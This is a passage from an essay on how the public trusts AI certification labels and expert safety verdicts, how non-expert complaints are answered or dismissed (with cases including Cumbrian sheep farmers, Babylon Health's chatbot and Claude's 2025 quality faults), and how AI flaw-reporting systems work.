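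Ideally, researchers would vary the quality of the verdict and see whether trust changes with it. Most have run a simpler test of whether people trust an AI system more when it has a label.

### Two experiments that disagree

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, found that people said they would trust an AI more if it had a certification label. The researchers surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the population in age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (recommending music, planning routes or comparing prices), and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each. They then read about a real label, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, and rated their trust again as if the AI had the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses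 and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by about 8 and 5 points.

The increase in trust for high-stakes uses was only about 0.3 of the typical spread between people, and some of it may come from the study's design. The study had no control group. Participants rated the AI twice and answered questions in between about how important the label's criteria were, so many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The foundation that owns the label also paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, though it had no part in the analysis.

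It is also unclear what people trusted the AI more to do. The label's 35 criteria cover matters such as encryption, the handling of personal data, keeping the service running and treating users equally. In separate interviews with 12 people, some pointed out that the label doesn't measure how often the AI is right. People's trust in a diagnostic AI still went up. That is reasonable if they were worried about their medical records, but anyone who expected better diagnoses because of the label had misread it.

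Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, got a different result. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to hand to a financial adviser. Each person saw one of four advisers:

- a robo-advisor (software that invests people's money) with no information about testing
- the same robo-advisor with a certificate from TÜV, a German agency best known for inspecting cars
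- the same robo-advisor with a mathematical proof that it takes account of the client's goals and attitude to risk
- a certified human

Average trust in the three robo-advisors was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5. The certified and proven ones scored slightly lower, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

The experiment was large enough to detect an increase like the Swiss one, which would be about 0.25 points here after adjusting for the spread of the ratings. With about 130 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the TÜV certificate runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.1 points, so the two experiments conflict. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, had also found that seals generally made no difference to trust in AI.

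### Explaining the conflict

One explanation is that people ignore labels they don't know or understand. This might explain their response to the mathematical proof, since few people have heard of one. It explains their response to TÜV less well, because TÜV is widely known in Germany.

The wording of the experiment may matter more. Participants who saw the certified robo-advisor read that TÜV had checked its standards and processes, but that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". If they took the disclaimer seriously, it was sensible not to trust the robo-advisor more. But participants who saw the proven version read that it had formal guarantees of working correctly, with a disclaimer only about its standards and processes, and they didn't trust it any more either. It is hard to believe that only the first group read carefully. Still, companies that print honest disclaimers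 next to their seals may find that the seals raise trust less.

Another explanation is the *trust tipping point*, an idea from research on website seals. Tausch and colleagues describe it as an upper limit, so that labels help systems that people don't yet trust much but add nothing above a certain level, whereas Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, describe it as a middle range, with labels working best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well at both extremes. The Swiss results fit either version, because the label helped more where trust started lower. The German results don't fit either version well, because trust in the plain robo-advisor was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, where a label should have had room to raise it.

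Tausch and colleagues also consider a gap between what people say and what they do. People gave an average of €51,700 to the plain robo-advisor, €54,500 to the certified one and €56,000 to the proven one. The median was €50,000 for the first two and €65,000 for the proven one. The researchers suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people realising it.

This is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. The differences in investment weren't statistically significant, and the gap between the plain and proven robo-advisors is compatible with anything from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The difference in medians looks large partly because people tend to choose round numbers, so a few different choices can move a median by thousands of euros. Stated trust also predicted investment fairly well, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the amounts invested. No real money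 was at stake, so the investment measure also recorded only what people said they would do.

A simpler explanation is that the Swiss participants had something to compare. They rated an AI without the label and then with it, which could suggest to them that the second must be better. Each German participant saw only one adviser and had no reason to notice what the others lacked. Consumers can be in either position. A buyer comparing two products may well choose the one with the seal, while somebody who already has a chatbot on her phone may never think about its certificate. But comparison can't be the full explanation if a 2026 experiment discussed below is right, because its participants trusted certified AI more even though they apparently didn't see both versions.

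### Who awarded the label

Public trust can follow the quality of the verdict only if people care who reached it, and there is some evidence that they do. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) ran two conjoint experiments with 203 people in Germany. In a conjoint experiment, people judge different combinations of features, which shows how much each feature affects their judgment. The certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy people thought the AI was. The criteria and frequency of certification had moderate effects, and self-certification had a negligible one.

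That is encouraging, since self-assessment is normal for frontier models. For high-risk uses, participants also put more trust in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for its development process or the company's management system. Many press releases blur this distinction. This suggests that an audit like those in California and Illinois, which covers a company's procedures or its compliance, should win less trust than a test of the model. Whether it would in practice depends on whether people find out what the auditor examined. Participants in a conjoint experiment are shown that information directly.

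Wischnewski and colleagues found something similar. Seals made no general difference to trust, but people who trusted the institution that issued the seal trusted the AI more. Trust in assessors ought to work this way, provided that people trust the right institutions, but the finding doesn't show that they do. A well-known body with no experience of testing AI might win more trust than METR, which most people have probably never heard of. In the robo-advisor experiment, the researchers used the name of TÜV's AI laboratory because it was familiar, although the laboratory wasn't yet certifying AI systems.

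Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom work with AI or software, and showed them labels modelled on the energy labels on household appliances. One said the label looked like something on a washing machine and called it "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The two main influences on the interviewees' trust were the credibility of the labelling authority and how easy the label was to use. They disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves.

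Researchers could test directly for warranted trust by telling one group that a seal comes from an assessor who passes 30% of unsafe systems, and another group that the same seal comes from an assessor who passes 80%. If both groups began by thinking that a system had an 80% chance of being safe, their estimates should rise to about 93% and 83%, as in the earlier example. A harder test would be to let people learn the assessor's record from experience, make a strict assessor lax without telling them, and see how long their trust lasted. Kahdan and colleagues varied the organisation, criteria and frequency of checks. These features are clues to an assessor's error rate, but a famous organisation with long criteria and yearly checks could still pass nearly everything.

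### Red, yellow and green

Most labels can only show that a product passed. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested one that could also show a poor rating. A hundred German speakers rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with no label and others with a red, yellow or green light. The light supposedly showed how far the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, but Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random and never told participants what each one required.

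Trust in the products rose as the light went from red to yellow to green, and the statistical evidence for this was very strong. Reassuringly, advertising slogans did not affect trust. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted green products more and red ones less than other participants did. Ideally, they would be the most likely to question what the colours were based on. But the instructions presented the lights as meaningful, and participants in a short experiment have little reason to doubt that.

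People can respond strongly to a favourable or unfavourable verdict without knowing anything about the quality of the assessment. That would be useful if a competent assessor issued the verdicts. But if a developer could buy a favourable verdict, it would mislead the same people just as effectively, and a careless unfavourable verdict would put them off a good product.

Participants rated products with no light about the same as products with a yellow light. In a voluntary scheme, this could lead customers to overrate unlabelled products. Suppose that out of 100 products, 30 deserve green, 40 yellow and 30 red, and that the makers of all the green products and half the yellow ones apply for a label. Of the 50 unlabelled products, 30 deserve red, so a customer who treats them all as yellow overrates 60% of them. Scharowski and colleagues also point out that when a label is missing, customers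 can't tell whether the product failed the audit or never had one.

Real customers might be more suspicious of an uncertified company than Pfeuffer's participants were, since the participants had no reason to think that a company was hiding a bad result. Whether that suspicion is justified depends on which companies apply for certification. Websites without TRUSTe's seal, for example, were more trustworthy than those with it.

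### What changes after people use the system

People can sometimes correct for a misleading label by using the product. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI vendor's summary of a 2026 experiment, describes 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was reliable for some of them and unreliable for others, and some had heard that it was certified. Before using it, those who had heard this trusted the system more than the others did (3.53 versus 3.19) and reported being slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, the certificate had no direct effect on trust, which depended most on how well the system had performed. The vendor sells help with certified AI, so its figures call for some caution.

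This comes close to the test for warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. Trust followed the system's performance once people could see the mistakes. People using the unreliable system also followed its correct advice more often if it was certified, a benefit that nobody would predict from the trust ratings.

Experience can mislead people too. At the end of the robo-advisor experiment, Tausch and colleagues told half the participants that their adviser had made 10% a year for five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. The first group rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7, and the second rated it at 3.4. Trust differed by 1.25 times the typical spread between people, far more than the certificate or the proof changed it. Yet participants were also told that the market was partly responsible for the result, so a lucky robo-advisor would win more trust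 this way than an unlucky one with better software.

Users may get no useful experience of the dangers that matter most in verdicts on frontier models. Experiments with fridges, robo-advisors and bacteria detectors can't show whether people would believe a verdict about engineered pandemics, or how they would react if two assessors disagreed about one. These experiments also ask people what they would use themselves. Somebody might use a chatbot because of its seal and still vote to restrict it because of what strangers could do with it.

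### Wanting tests and believing them

People clearly favour independent assessment. Scharowski and colleagues asked their Swiss sample an open-ended question, "who do you think should be responsible for awarding such a label?" About 49% named the government and 37% a non-governmental organisation, while only 5% named a company. The sample is small and from one country, and the survey predates the current arguments about who should assess frontier models. But the preference is so lopsided that a larger Swiss sample would be unlikely to reverse it.

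Experts may be somewhat less enthusiastic about certification than the public. OwnYourAI also summarises a 2026 study in which researchers interviewed 15 experts and 15 lay users. The lay users viewed certification more positively, but both groups preferred independent certifiers and wanted mandatory certification and frequent checks for high-risk AI. The experts added that in medicine an assessor should test the doctor and the AI working together. Thirty interviews can reveal what people think about, but they can't show how common each opinion is.

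People can want independent tests of AI while doubting that the testers are any good, just as they can want every accused murderer to have a trial without believing every verdict. In the Swiss survey, 81% would rather use an AI with the label than one without it, but only 55% thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. Tausch and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors said that certification was very important when looking for a financial adviser. But among their own participants, certification did not increase trust in a robo-advisor.

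People may also believe that an AI system has been tested when it hasn't. According to Pfeuffer, earlier research shows that people often assume, without good grounds, that AI in areas such as healthcare and hiring already has safeguards. Someone who assumes this can trust the system without a label and may see no reason to ask for one.

Even people who ask for a particular kind of test may not know what it would establish. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants understood verification seals the least of the seals studied, but wanted verification the most. A customer who wants verification without understanding it could easily mistake a proof that a robo-advisor follows her risk preferences for a promise that she won't lose money.

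## How non-expert opinion is discredited

A customer who misreads a robo-advisor's certificate may still notice that a certified chatbot has told her to take the wrong pills, which is a reason not to leave AI safety entirely to experts. If she reports this, the assessor can *answer* her with evidence that the advice was right. He can *undercut* her by showing that she couldn't know, perhaps because she was using a different chatbot. Or he can *shut her out* by refusing to consider anything she says.

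### When each response is fair

It is always fair to answer a non-expert's opinion with honest evidence. An assessor who asks a chatbot the same question 1,000 times and publishes the replies has treated the non-expert well, even if the replies show that she was mistaken.

Undercutting a non-expert's opinion is fair when the objection concerns her access to the fact in dispute. For example, it is fair to point out that she tested last year's version of a chatbot. Her lack of a computer science degree is usually not a good reason to dismiss her opinion, because nobody needs one to compare the chatbot's advice with the leaflet in the pill box. Like any undercutting defeater, even a fair objection leaves open whether the chatbot is safe.

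Shutting someone out can also be fair, but only under three conditions:

1. Her claim falls within the domain that the assessor examined.
2. He has a reliable verdict on that very question, not on a neighbouring one.
3. She has no evidence that he lacked.

Perpetual motion machines meet all three. Physicists don't read every new design, because well-tested laws rule out the whole class and the inventor usually hasn't measured anything new. The American patent office rarely asks inventors for a working model, but it can ask for one when somebody claims perpetual motion, so even this inventor can get a hearing if he brings a machine that runs.

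Complaints about AI seldom meet the conditions for dismissal. Most safety verdicts cover only a few dangers, most assessors have unknown error rates, and no assessor has seen the user's own conversation with the system. An assessor also has to listen to her, at least briefly, to find out whether her evidence is new. He can fairly dismiss a complaint that repeats a point he has already checked, but he can't fairly dismiss everyone who isn't an expert. Even under pre-emption, where an expert's judgment replaces a lay person's own reasons, lay people need to set aside only the reasons the expert has already considered.

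### Deciding who counts

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists decide whom to ignore. He used *boundary work* to mean their efforts to separate science from everything else. He asked what scientists gain from this separation, whereas philosophers had looked for the feature that makes something science. He argued that scientists gain authority, careers, the power to deny both to "pseudoscientists", and protection from political interference.

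One of his examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who competed with clergymen and engineers for public respect. Tyndall described science in two defensible ways and chose between them according to whom he wanted to keep out. To exclude the clergy, he presented it as practical and based on experiment, while to exclude engineers he presented it as theoretical and worth doing even if nobody could use it.

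Boundary work sometimes excludes people who are in fact wrong. Anatomists in Edinburgh excluded the phrenologists, who judged people's characters by the bumps on their skulls, and phrenology was wrong. But the anatomists would have gained from excluding their rivals even if phrenology had been right, so the exclusion alone gave the public very little evidence against it.

Experts also tend to assume that people disagree with them out of ignorance and would change their minds if someone explained the facts. Sociologists call this the *deficit model*. It is sometimes true, but Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) found an exception in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*. Among about 1,500 American adults, those who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided over climate change, rather than the most worried about it. An assessor who assumes ignorance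 will explain the test to a critic who may already understand it and object to the pass mark.

Prejudice can do similar damage. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves, as when people disbelieve the reliable witness in the earlier example because of her race or sex. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) quotes Fricker's description of this as a wrong done to someone "in their capacity as a knower".

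*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) reports Pozzi's suggestion that American software for predicting opioid misuse may do patients this kind of injustice. For example, a patient may say she is in pain, but her doctor doesn't believe her because the software gave her a high risk score. If experts had certified the software, she would probably find it even harder to be believed. Not every disbelieved patient has suffered an injustice, though, because some people lie to get opioids, and a doctor who doubts a patient on good evidence isn't prejudiced.

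Labels such as "doomer", "alarmist" and "Luddite" are a more casual way to exclude people. "Doomer" covers both somebody who is sure that AI will kill everyone and somebody who thinks a 5% chance of that is too high, so a good answer to the first person does not address the second person's concern. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811. Many were skilled machine operators who understood the machines quite well and objected to owners using them to cut wages and make shoddy cloth.

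### What the assessor loses

If an assessor takes disagreement with his verdict as proof of incompetence, no critic can show him a mistake, because he will dismiss anyone who tries. In the earlier example, the careful assessor passed 82 systems, 6 of them unsafe. Suppose outsiders complain about 24 of the 82, including 5 of the 6 unsafe ones. Then 19 of the 24 complaints, or 79%, are wrong, and the assessor may well feel that his critics are incompetent.

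He should still check all 24 complaints. If he does so correctly, he will withdraw 5 passes, and only one of the 77 systems that still have a pass will be unsafe. The odds that a system with his pass is safe will rise from 12.7:1 to 76:1. If he ignores the complaints, the odds will stay at 12.7:1, but anyone who later judges him by his track record will see no mistakes in it.

### The sheep farmers

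The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a well-known case of experts ignoring what outsiders knew. In spring 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster on the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the agriculture ministry found lamb there on 13 May with 1,500 becquerels of radiation per kilogram, 50% over the official limit. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. Restrictions across the country affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, around a fifth of the national flock.

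The ministry's scientists expected the problem to be short-lived because they thought soil would lock up the caesium and keep it out of the grass. Clay soils do this, but in the acid, peaty soils of Cumbria's hills the caesium kept getting back into the grass. In 2000, edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected* reported that 389 British farms were still under restrictions. The last controls in England and Wales ended in 2012.

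The sheep farmers described in Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) and related work didn't know the chemistry of caesium and needed scientists to tell them which sheep were contaminated, but they knew sheep and hills. When scientists planned to fence sheep into plots to test whether a clay mineral would reduce contamination, the farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition in pens. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep sheep down in the valleys, where the farmers knew there wasn't enough grass.

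The radiation scientists had no good reason to ignore the farmers about how penned sheep behave, because this was outside the scientists' domain. They also damaged their credibility by sounding certain. *The science of the lambs* (Collins and Pinch, 2009) quotes a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

### The shoppers who were wrong

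The Economist's *U.K. lamb sales victim of Chernobyl fall-out* reported in July 1986 that British consumers wrongly thought lamb was dangerous after the disaster. A rough calculation supports the experts' view that it was safe. Someone who ate 10 kilograms of lamb in a year, all of it at the 1,500 becquerels per kilogram that alarmed the ministry, would receive about 0.2 millisieverts of radiation. The average person in Britain gets more than ten times that every year from other sources.

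The experts were right to resist this alarm, but the shoppers weren't stupid. They had just seen the government ban the movement of sheep, and they couldn't tell from the ban that the limit behind it had a wide safety margin. Showing them the calculation could have answered their concern, whereas jokes about hysterical housewives would only have confirmed that officials weren't listening.

Officials can also keep treating a risk as serious after the reasons for doing so have gone. In its final review, the Food Standards Agency judged the risk very low even for someone who eats a large quantity of lamb. It concluded that the controls were no longer proportionate and did little to reduce the dose. By then, the farmers had reason to contest a verdict of "unsafe".

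### The AIDS activists

The shoppers had no special knowledge of radiation, but the AIDS activists of the 1980s knew something important about the drug trials they wanted to change. Researchers wanted tidy trials in which patients took no other drugs, some patients got a placebo, and the researchers counted deaths. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how activists without medical training got the researchers to take their objections seriously.

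The researchers were experts in separating a drug's effect from chance, but the activists knew more about how dying people behave in a trial. Some participants had their pills analysed to find out whether they were on the placebo, shared drugs with one another, or secretly took other medicines, so the trial was less controlled than it appeared. Activists argued that researchers should admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines openly, because people would then follow the rules and the results would apply to real patients.

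Epstein explains how AIDS activists became credible. They learned the vocabulary of virology and trial design, spoke for the patients the trials needed, combined moral arguments with scientific ones, and took sides in an existing dispute among experts. Some statisticians had long preferred broader trials, and the activists' support strengthened their position. Activists later sat on the committees that planned government trials.

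AIDS activists were sometimes wrong. Many had pressed regulators to approve drugs based on immune-cell counts, which change faster than death rates. In 1993 a large European trial called Concorde found that giving the drug AZT early raised those counts without measurably lengthening patients' lives. Some activists then asked for stricter trials, which is roughly how an expert should respond to bad news.

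### Babylon and the "troll"

Babylon Health, a British company, ran a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms and advised them what to do. David Watkins, a cancer consultant, spent years testing it and posting the results on Twitter, at first anonymously. In February 2020 he identified himself and presented an example at the Royal Society of Medicine, in which he had posed as a 67-year-old man who smoked 20 cigarettes a day and had central chest pain at rest. *Row over Babylon's chatbot shows lack of regulation* (Iacobucci, 2020) reports that the chatbot suggested gastritis, an inflamed stomach, and didn't mention the heart.

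Babylon responded to the physician's concerns with a press release calling him a troll. It said that he had run about 2,400 tests and raised fewer than 100 results as concerns, which a panel of clinicians had reviewed. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for '2,400 Twitter troll tests'*, Babylon claimed that most of these concerns were mistaken and 20 were genuine errors.

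In its press release, Babylon tried both to answer Watkins and to exclude him from the discussion. It was entitled to try to answer him with the panel's findings. Pulse's *Babylon launches 'troll' attack on doctor who tested AI app* also reports an offer to let any objective expert assess all of his data, which was a good idea. Calling him a troll did not strengthen the findings or the offer, and only gave people a reason not to listen to him.

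Even the good part of the answer, the figure of 20 errors in 2,400 tests, was weaker than it looked. That is one error in every 120 tests, and because Watkins chose the tests himself, the rate for ordinary patients could be much higher or lower. But Babylon said people had used the chatbot millions of times. If it missed something serious in only one consultation in 10,000, it would still do so 100 times in every million.

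Babylon also pointed out that the National Health Service had reviewed its symptom checker and praised its "robust assessment methodology". That review judged how Babylon validated the product, so it didn't address Watkins's claim that the chatbot had missed a likely heart problem in a particular case. The medical devices regulator had registered the chatbot as a low-risk device, but this didn't address his claim either, because registration didn't require the regulator to assess the chatbot (Lomas, 2021, *uk's mhra says it has 'concerns' about babylon health*). *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as 'troll'* (Digital Health, 2020) reports a further defence, that no patient had reported harm. But a patient whose heart attack the chatbot mistook for indigestion may die before reporting it, or may never find out that the chatbot was to blame.

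Babylon and Watkins disagree about who refused to talk. Babylon said it had repeatedly invited him in. Watkins told Pulse that in May 2018, after finding what he considered dangerous flaws, he had asked to meet the company and regulators and got no acknowledgement.

In December 2020 the regulator wrote to Watkins: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." The public learned of the letter from the press three months later. Babylon replied that the regulator had made no public statement about the product's safety and had imposed no penalty (Lintern, 2021, *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*). Both points were true, but the regulator had told Watkins that confidentiality prevented it from saying more about any investigation.

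MedCity News' *Babylon Health's CEO 'Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes'* reports that Babylon employees had told Watkins they shared his concerns, in emails they sent anonymously because they were afraid to speak publicly. He had anticipated this in 2020, when he asked how employees were meant to speak up if they saw the company treat critics this way.

### When users said Claude had got worse

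Watkins was a doctor, but the people who complained about Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025 were ordinary users, many of them programmers. They said the answers had got worse, and Anthropic admitted in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that they were right. From 5 August, a fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

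At first, only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. After a routine change on 29 August the share grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once that had happened to a user, their next request was likely to go there too, so some people were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

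The users knew how Claude had handled their work in July and how it was handling it now. Anthropic had test results and a constant flow of complaints. It says the early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, which is believable. It also says its tests didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

A test can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right. Chance alone will typically move its score by about 1.3 percentage points from one run to the next. If a fault ruins 0.8% of the answers, the score drops by only about 0.6 points, and nobody will notice. Millions of users see far more answers than any test does, and some will be unlucky enough to see the fault repeatedly.

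Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 9 September, the programmer Simon Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) noted the company's report that two faults had been resolved. Anthropic gave its full explanation on 17 September, about six weeks after the first fault.

Some users who complained that Claude had got worse suspected Anthropic of degrading it on purpose when demand was high, which Anthropic flatly denied. If the denial is true, these users were wrong about the cause but still right that Claude had got worse. An expert who refutes their explanation hasn't answered their complaint, just as a doctor can't dismiss a patient's chest pain because she is wrong about what causes it.

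These were faults of quality, and no assessor's safety verdict was at stake. But a verdict on Sonnet 4 would have covered a model that, for some users, no longer behaved as it had in testing, even though its name was the same. Users were better placed to notice the change than any assessor who had finished testing months before.

### The limits of lay expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans accept that experts had wrongly ignored people such as the Cumbrian farmers. But they say the farmers were uncertified experts on hill sheep, not lay people. On their view, "lay expertise" is a misleading phrase, and the case for listening to the farmers doesn't support listening to just anyone.

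Collins and Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, which is enough knowledge to do the work, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to discuss it sensibly with the people who do. The farmers had contributory expertise about sheep, and the leading AIDS activists acquired interactional expertise about virology. Most people have neither on most questions, and Collins and Evans would then exclude them from the technical part of a decision, though not from the political part.

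This seems right about who should weigh the evidence, but less helpful about who should be able to report it. A user with no expertise can forward a chatbot's reply to an expert. Wynne objected for a different reason, that Collins and Evans let scientists decide what the question was. If an assessor asks only whether a model helps terrorists, a teacher worried about her pupils counts as having no relevant expertise, because the assessment doesn't cover pupils.

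Still, treating every objection as equal can be disastrous. Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* notes that Epstein's book on AIDS also covers the dispute over the cause of the disease. Peter Duesberg, a respected biologist, denied that HIV causes AIDS. Scientists answered him with a great deal of evidence, but in 2000 Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president, put Duesberg and other doubters on an advisory panel alongside mainstream scientists, as if the question were open. His government delayed giving out effective drugs, and researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. Mbeki could justifiably have left the doubters off the panel, because by 2000 they had no evidence that other scientists lacked.

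### Experts who warn of danger

Experts can be discredited too. When one says that an AI system is dangerous, people who want to sell or use it may reply that the expert stands to gain from fear. According to Lomas, Watkins recalled that in 2018 Babylon blamed criticism of its chatbot on people with vested interests. Watkins told Pulse that he had no connection with health technology or AI.

The charge is more plausible against an AI company. In October 2025 David Sacks, the Trump adviser who also questioned METR's ties, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it. A big company might like rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, which is a good reason to read its proposals carefully. But that motive has almost no bearing on whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon.

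How much a motive matters depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher with nothing to gain would warn the public 90% of the time if a system were dangerous and 30% of the time if it weren't. Her warning triples the odds of danger. If her donors like alarming news, the figures might be 95% and 60%, and her warning raises the odds by a factor of about 1.6. That is roughly half the original factor, but her warning is still evidence of danger. It could be ignored completely only if she would give it just as often about a safe system. The same reasoning applies to a developer's employee who says a system is safe.

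The researcher can also make her motives matter less by publishing a test that others can repeat. If a dozen people with different funders ask the system the same question and get the same recipe for poison, it no longer matters who pays her.

### What a fair procedure needs

Most people who find a problem with an AI system can't arrange for a dozen others to reproduce it. They need somewhere to report it, which many companies don't provide. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies.

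Even those policies often exclude what ordinary users notice. Of the seven that mentioned *hallucinations* (false statements that a model makes up), one accepted reports of them. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful or insecure output, and twelve didn't. Companies explained that such problems can be hard to reproduce, impossible to patch, or irrelevant to security. These are fair reasons not to pay a reward, but they don't justify leaving the reports unread, especially since Piao and colleagues found that most publicly recorded AI incidents concern harmful content rather than the technical flaws that companies prefer to hear about.

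*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found them hard to discover and inconsistent. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Companies seldom seemed to share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so a person who found a flaw had to fill in a separate form for each company.

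Longpre and colleagues built a single form for reporting flaws in AI systems. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which is illegal even to possess and has to go to the proper authorities instead. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can keep the finished report or send it to any number of developers, government agencies and public databases at once, though the form can't make any of them reply. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they haven't yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

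Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most existing reporting systems collect little more than the model's name. Claude's routing fault affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's service. If complaints had recorded which service people were using, they would have pointed to the servers much sooner. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that details such as the number of people harmed may be too hard to judge at first and could follow in a later report.

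People who report problems also need protection. A *safe harbour* is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the rest. A safe harbour wouldn't have helped Babylon's employees, because they were afraid of their own employer, and anonymity matters more for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes government reporting systems in other fields that accept anonymous or confidential reports. These systems typically require companies to report harm and allow the public to report it too.

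The procedure should accept reports before anyone gets hurt. Watkins could show only that a chatbot had missed the warning signs in a man he made up, not that it had injured a patient. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on how they handle AI risks, including whether official reporting covers near misses and whether governments have published records of how they received and handled particular incidents. Outsiders could use such records to check whether anyone acts on the reports, which they can't do with only a company's assurance that it takes all feedback seriously.

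None of these proposals specifies who should judge a report. The person whose verdict it challenges shouldn't be the only judge, because they have a stake in the outcome. A second assessor could read the report, say whether its claim was right, wrong or impossible to check, and give a reason. People should be able to challenge a verdict of "unsafe" in the same way, since a false alarm can deprive patients of a system they need.

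Handling reports from non-experts would take less work than assessors may fear. If 10,000 reports arrived in a year and each took 15 minutes to sort, that would take 2,500 hours, which is less than two people's full-time work. Checking the promising ones would take much longer, but sorting would also reveal when 300 strangers had made the same complaint in the same week. Once assessors have answered a claim properly and published the answer, they can send a link to the next person who makes it, and reopen the case only if somebody brings new evidence.

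## What follows when the expert verdict is wrong

New evidence sometimes shows that a verdict has failed, and what should happen next depends on how it failed. Suppose experts have given a verdict on a medical chatbot that advises adults about common medicines. It may be a false pass or a false alarm, but there are two other possible failures:

1. A *stretched* verdict was correct, but somebody applied it outside its conditions. For example, the experts passed the chatbot for adults, and a school gave it to 12-year-olds.
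2. An *outdated* verdict was correct until something changed. For example, the developer updated the chatbot, and the new version confuses two drugs.

If a 12-year-old takes the wrong dose, newspapers will report that experts had certified the chatbot, and most readers will assume the experts were wrong to pass it. But a better assessor or better tests wouldn't have helped if the school ignored the age limit or the developer changed the chatbot a week after certification. The assessor may still share the blame, for instance if she left the age limit out of her summary.

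### Why a trusted mistake does more harm

Suppose 1,000 hospitals are deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system that is unsafe. If each hospital tests it separately and has a 30% chance of missing the fault, about 300 will buy it, and the other 700 can warn them. If all 1,000 follow one assessor who has the same 30% chance of missing it, there is a 70% chance that no hospital buys the system and a 30% chance that they all do. The average number of hospitals that buy it is 300 either way, so following a more skilled assessor would reduce mistakes on average. But when the assessor is wrong, every hospital makes the same mistake at once, and none knows to warn the others.

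People also drop their own checks once they trust somebody else's. If the assessor misses 30% of unsafe systems and a hospital's own test misses 50%, 15% of unsafe systems get past both, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. If the hospital stops testing because the system has a certificate, 30% get through, which is fewer than the 50% the hospital would miss alone but twice as many as when both tested.

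When a hospital relies on a mistaken certificate, the harm falls on patients who never agreed to rely on it and may not know it exists, whereas a man who privately decides that a chatbot is a good doctor mostly endangers himself. The patients may also struggle to hold anyone responsible. The hospital can point to the certificate, the assessor can say the developer withheld information, and the developer can say it passed the assessor's tests, and each might be partly right.

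### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals relied on a warning system that performed much worse than its developer had reported. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software most American hospitals use, released a model to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic had developed and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

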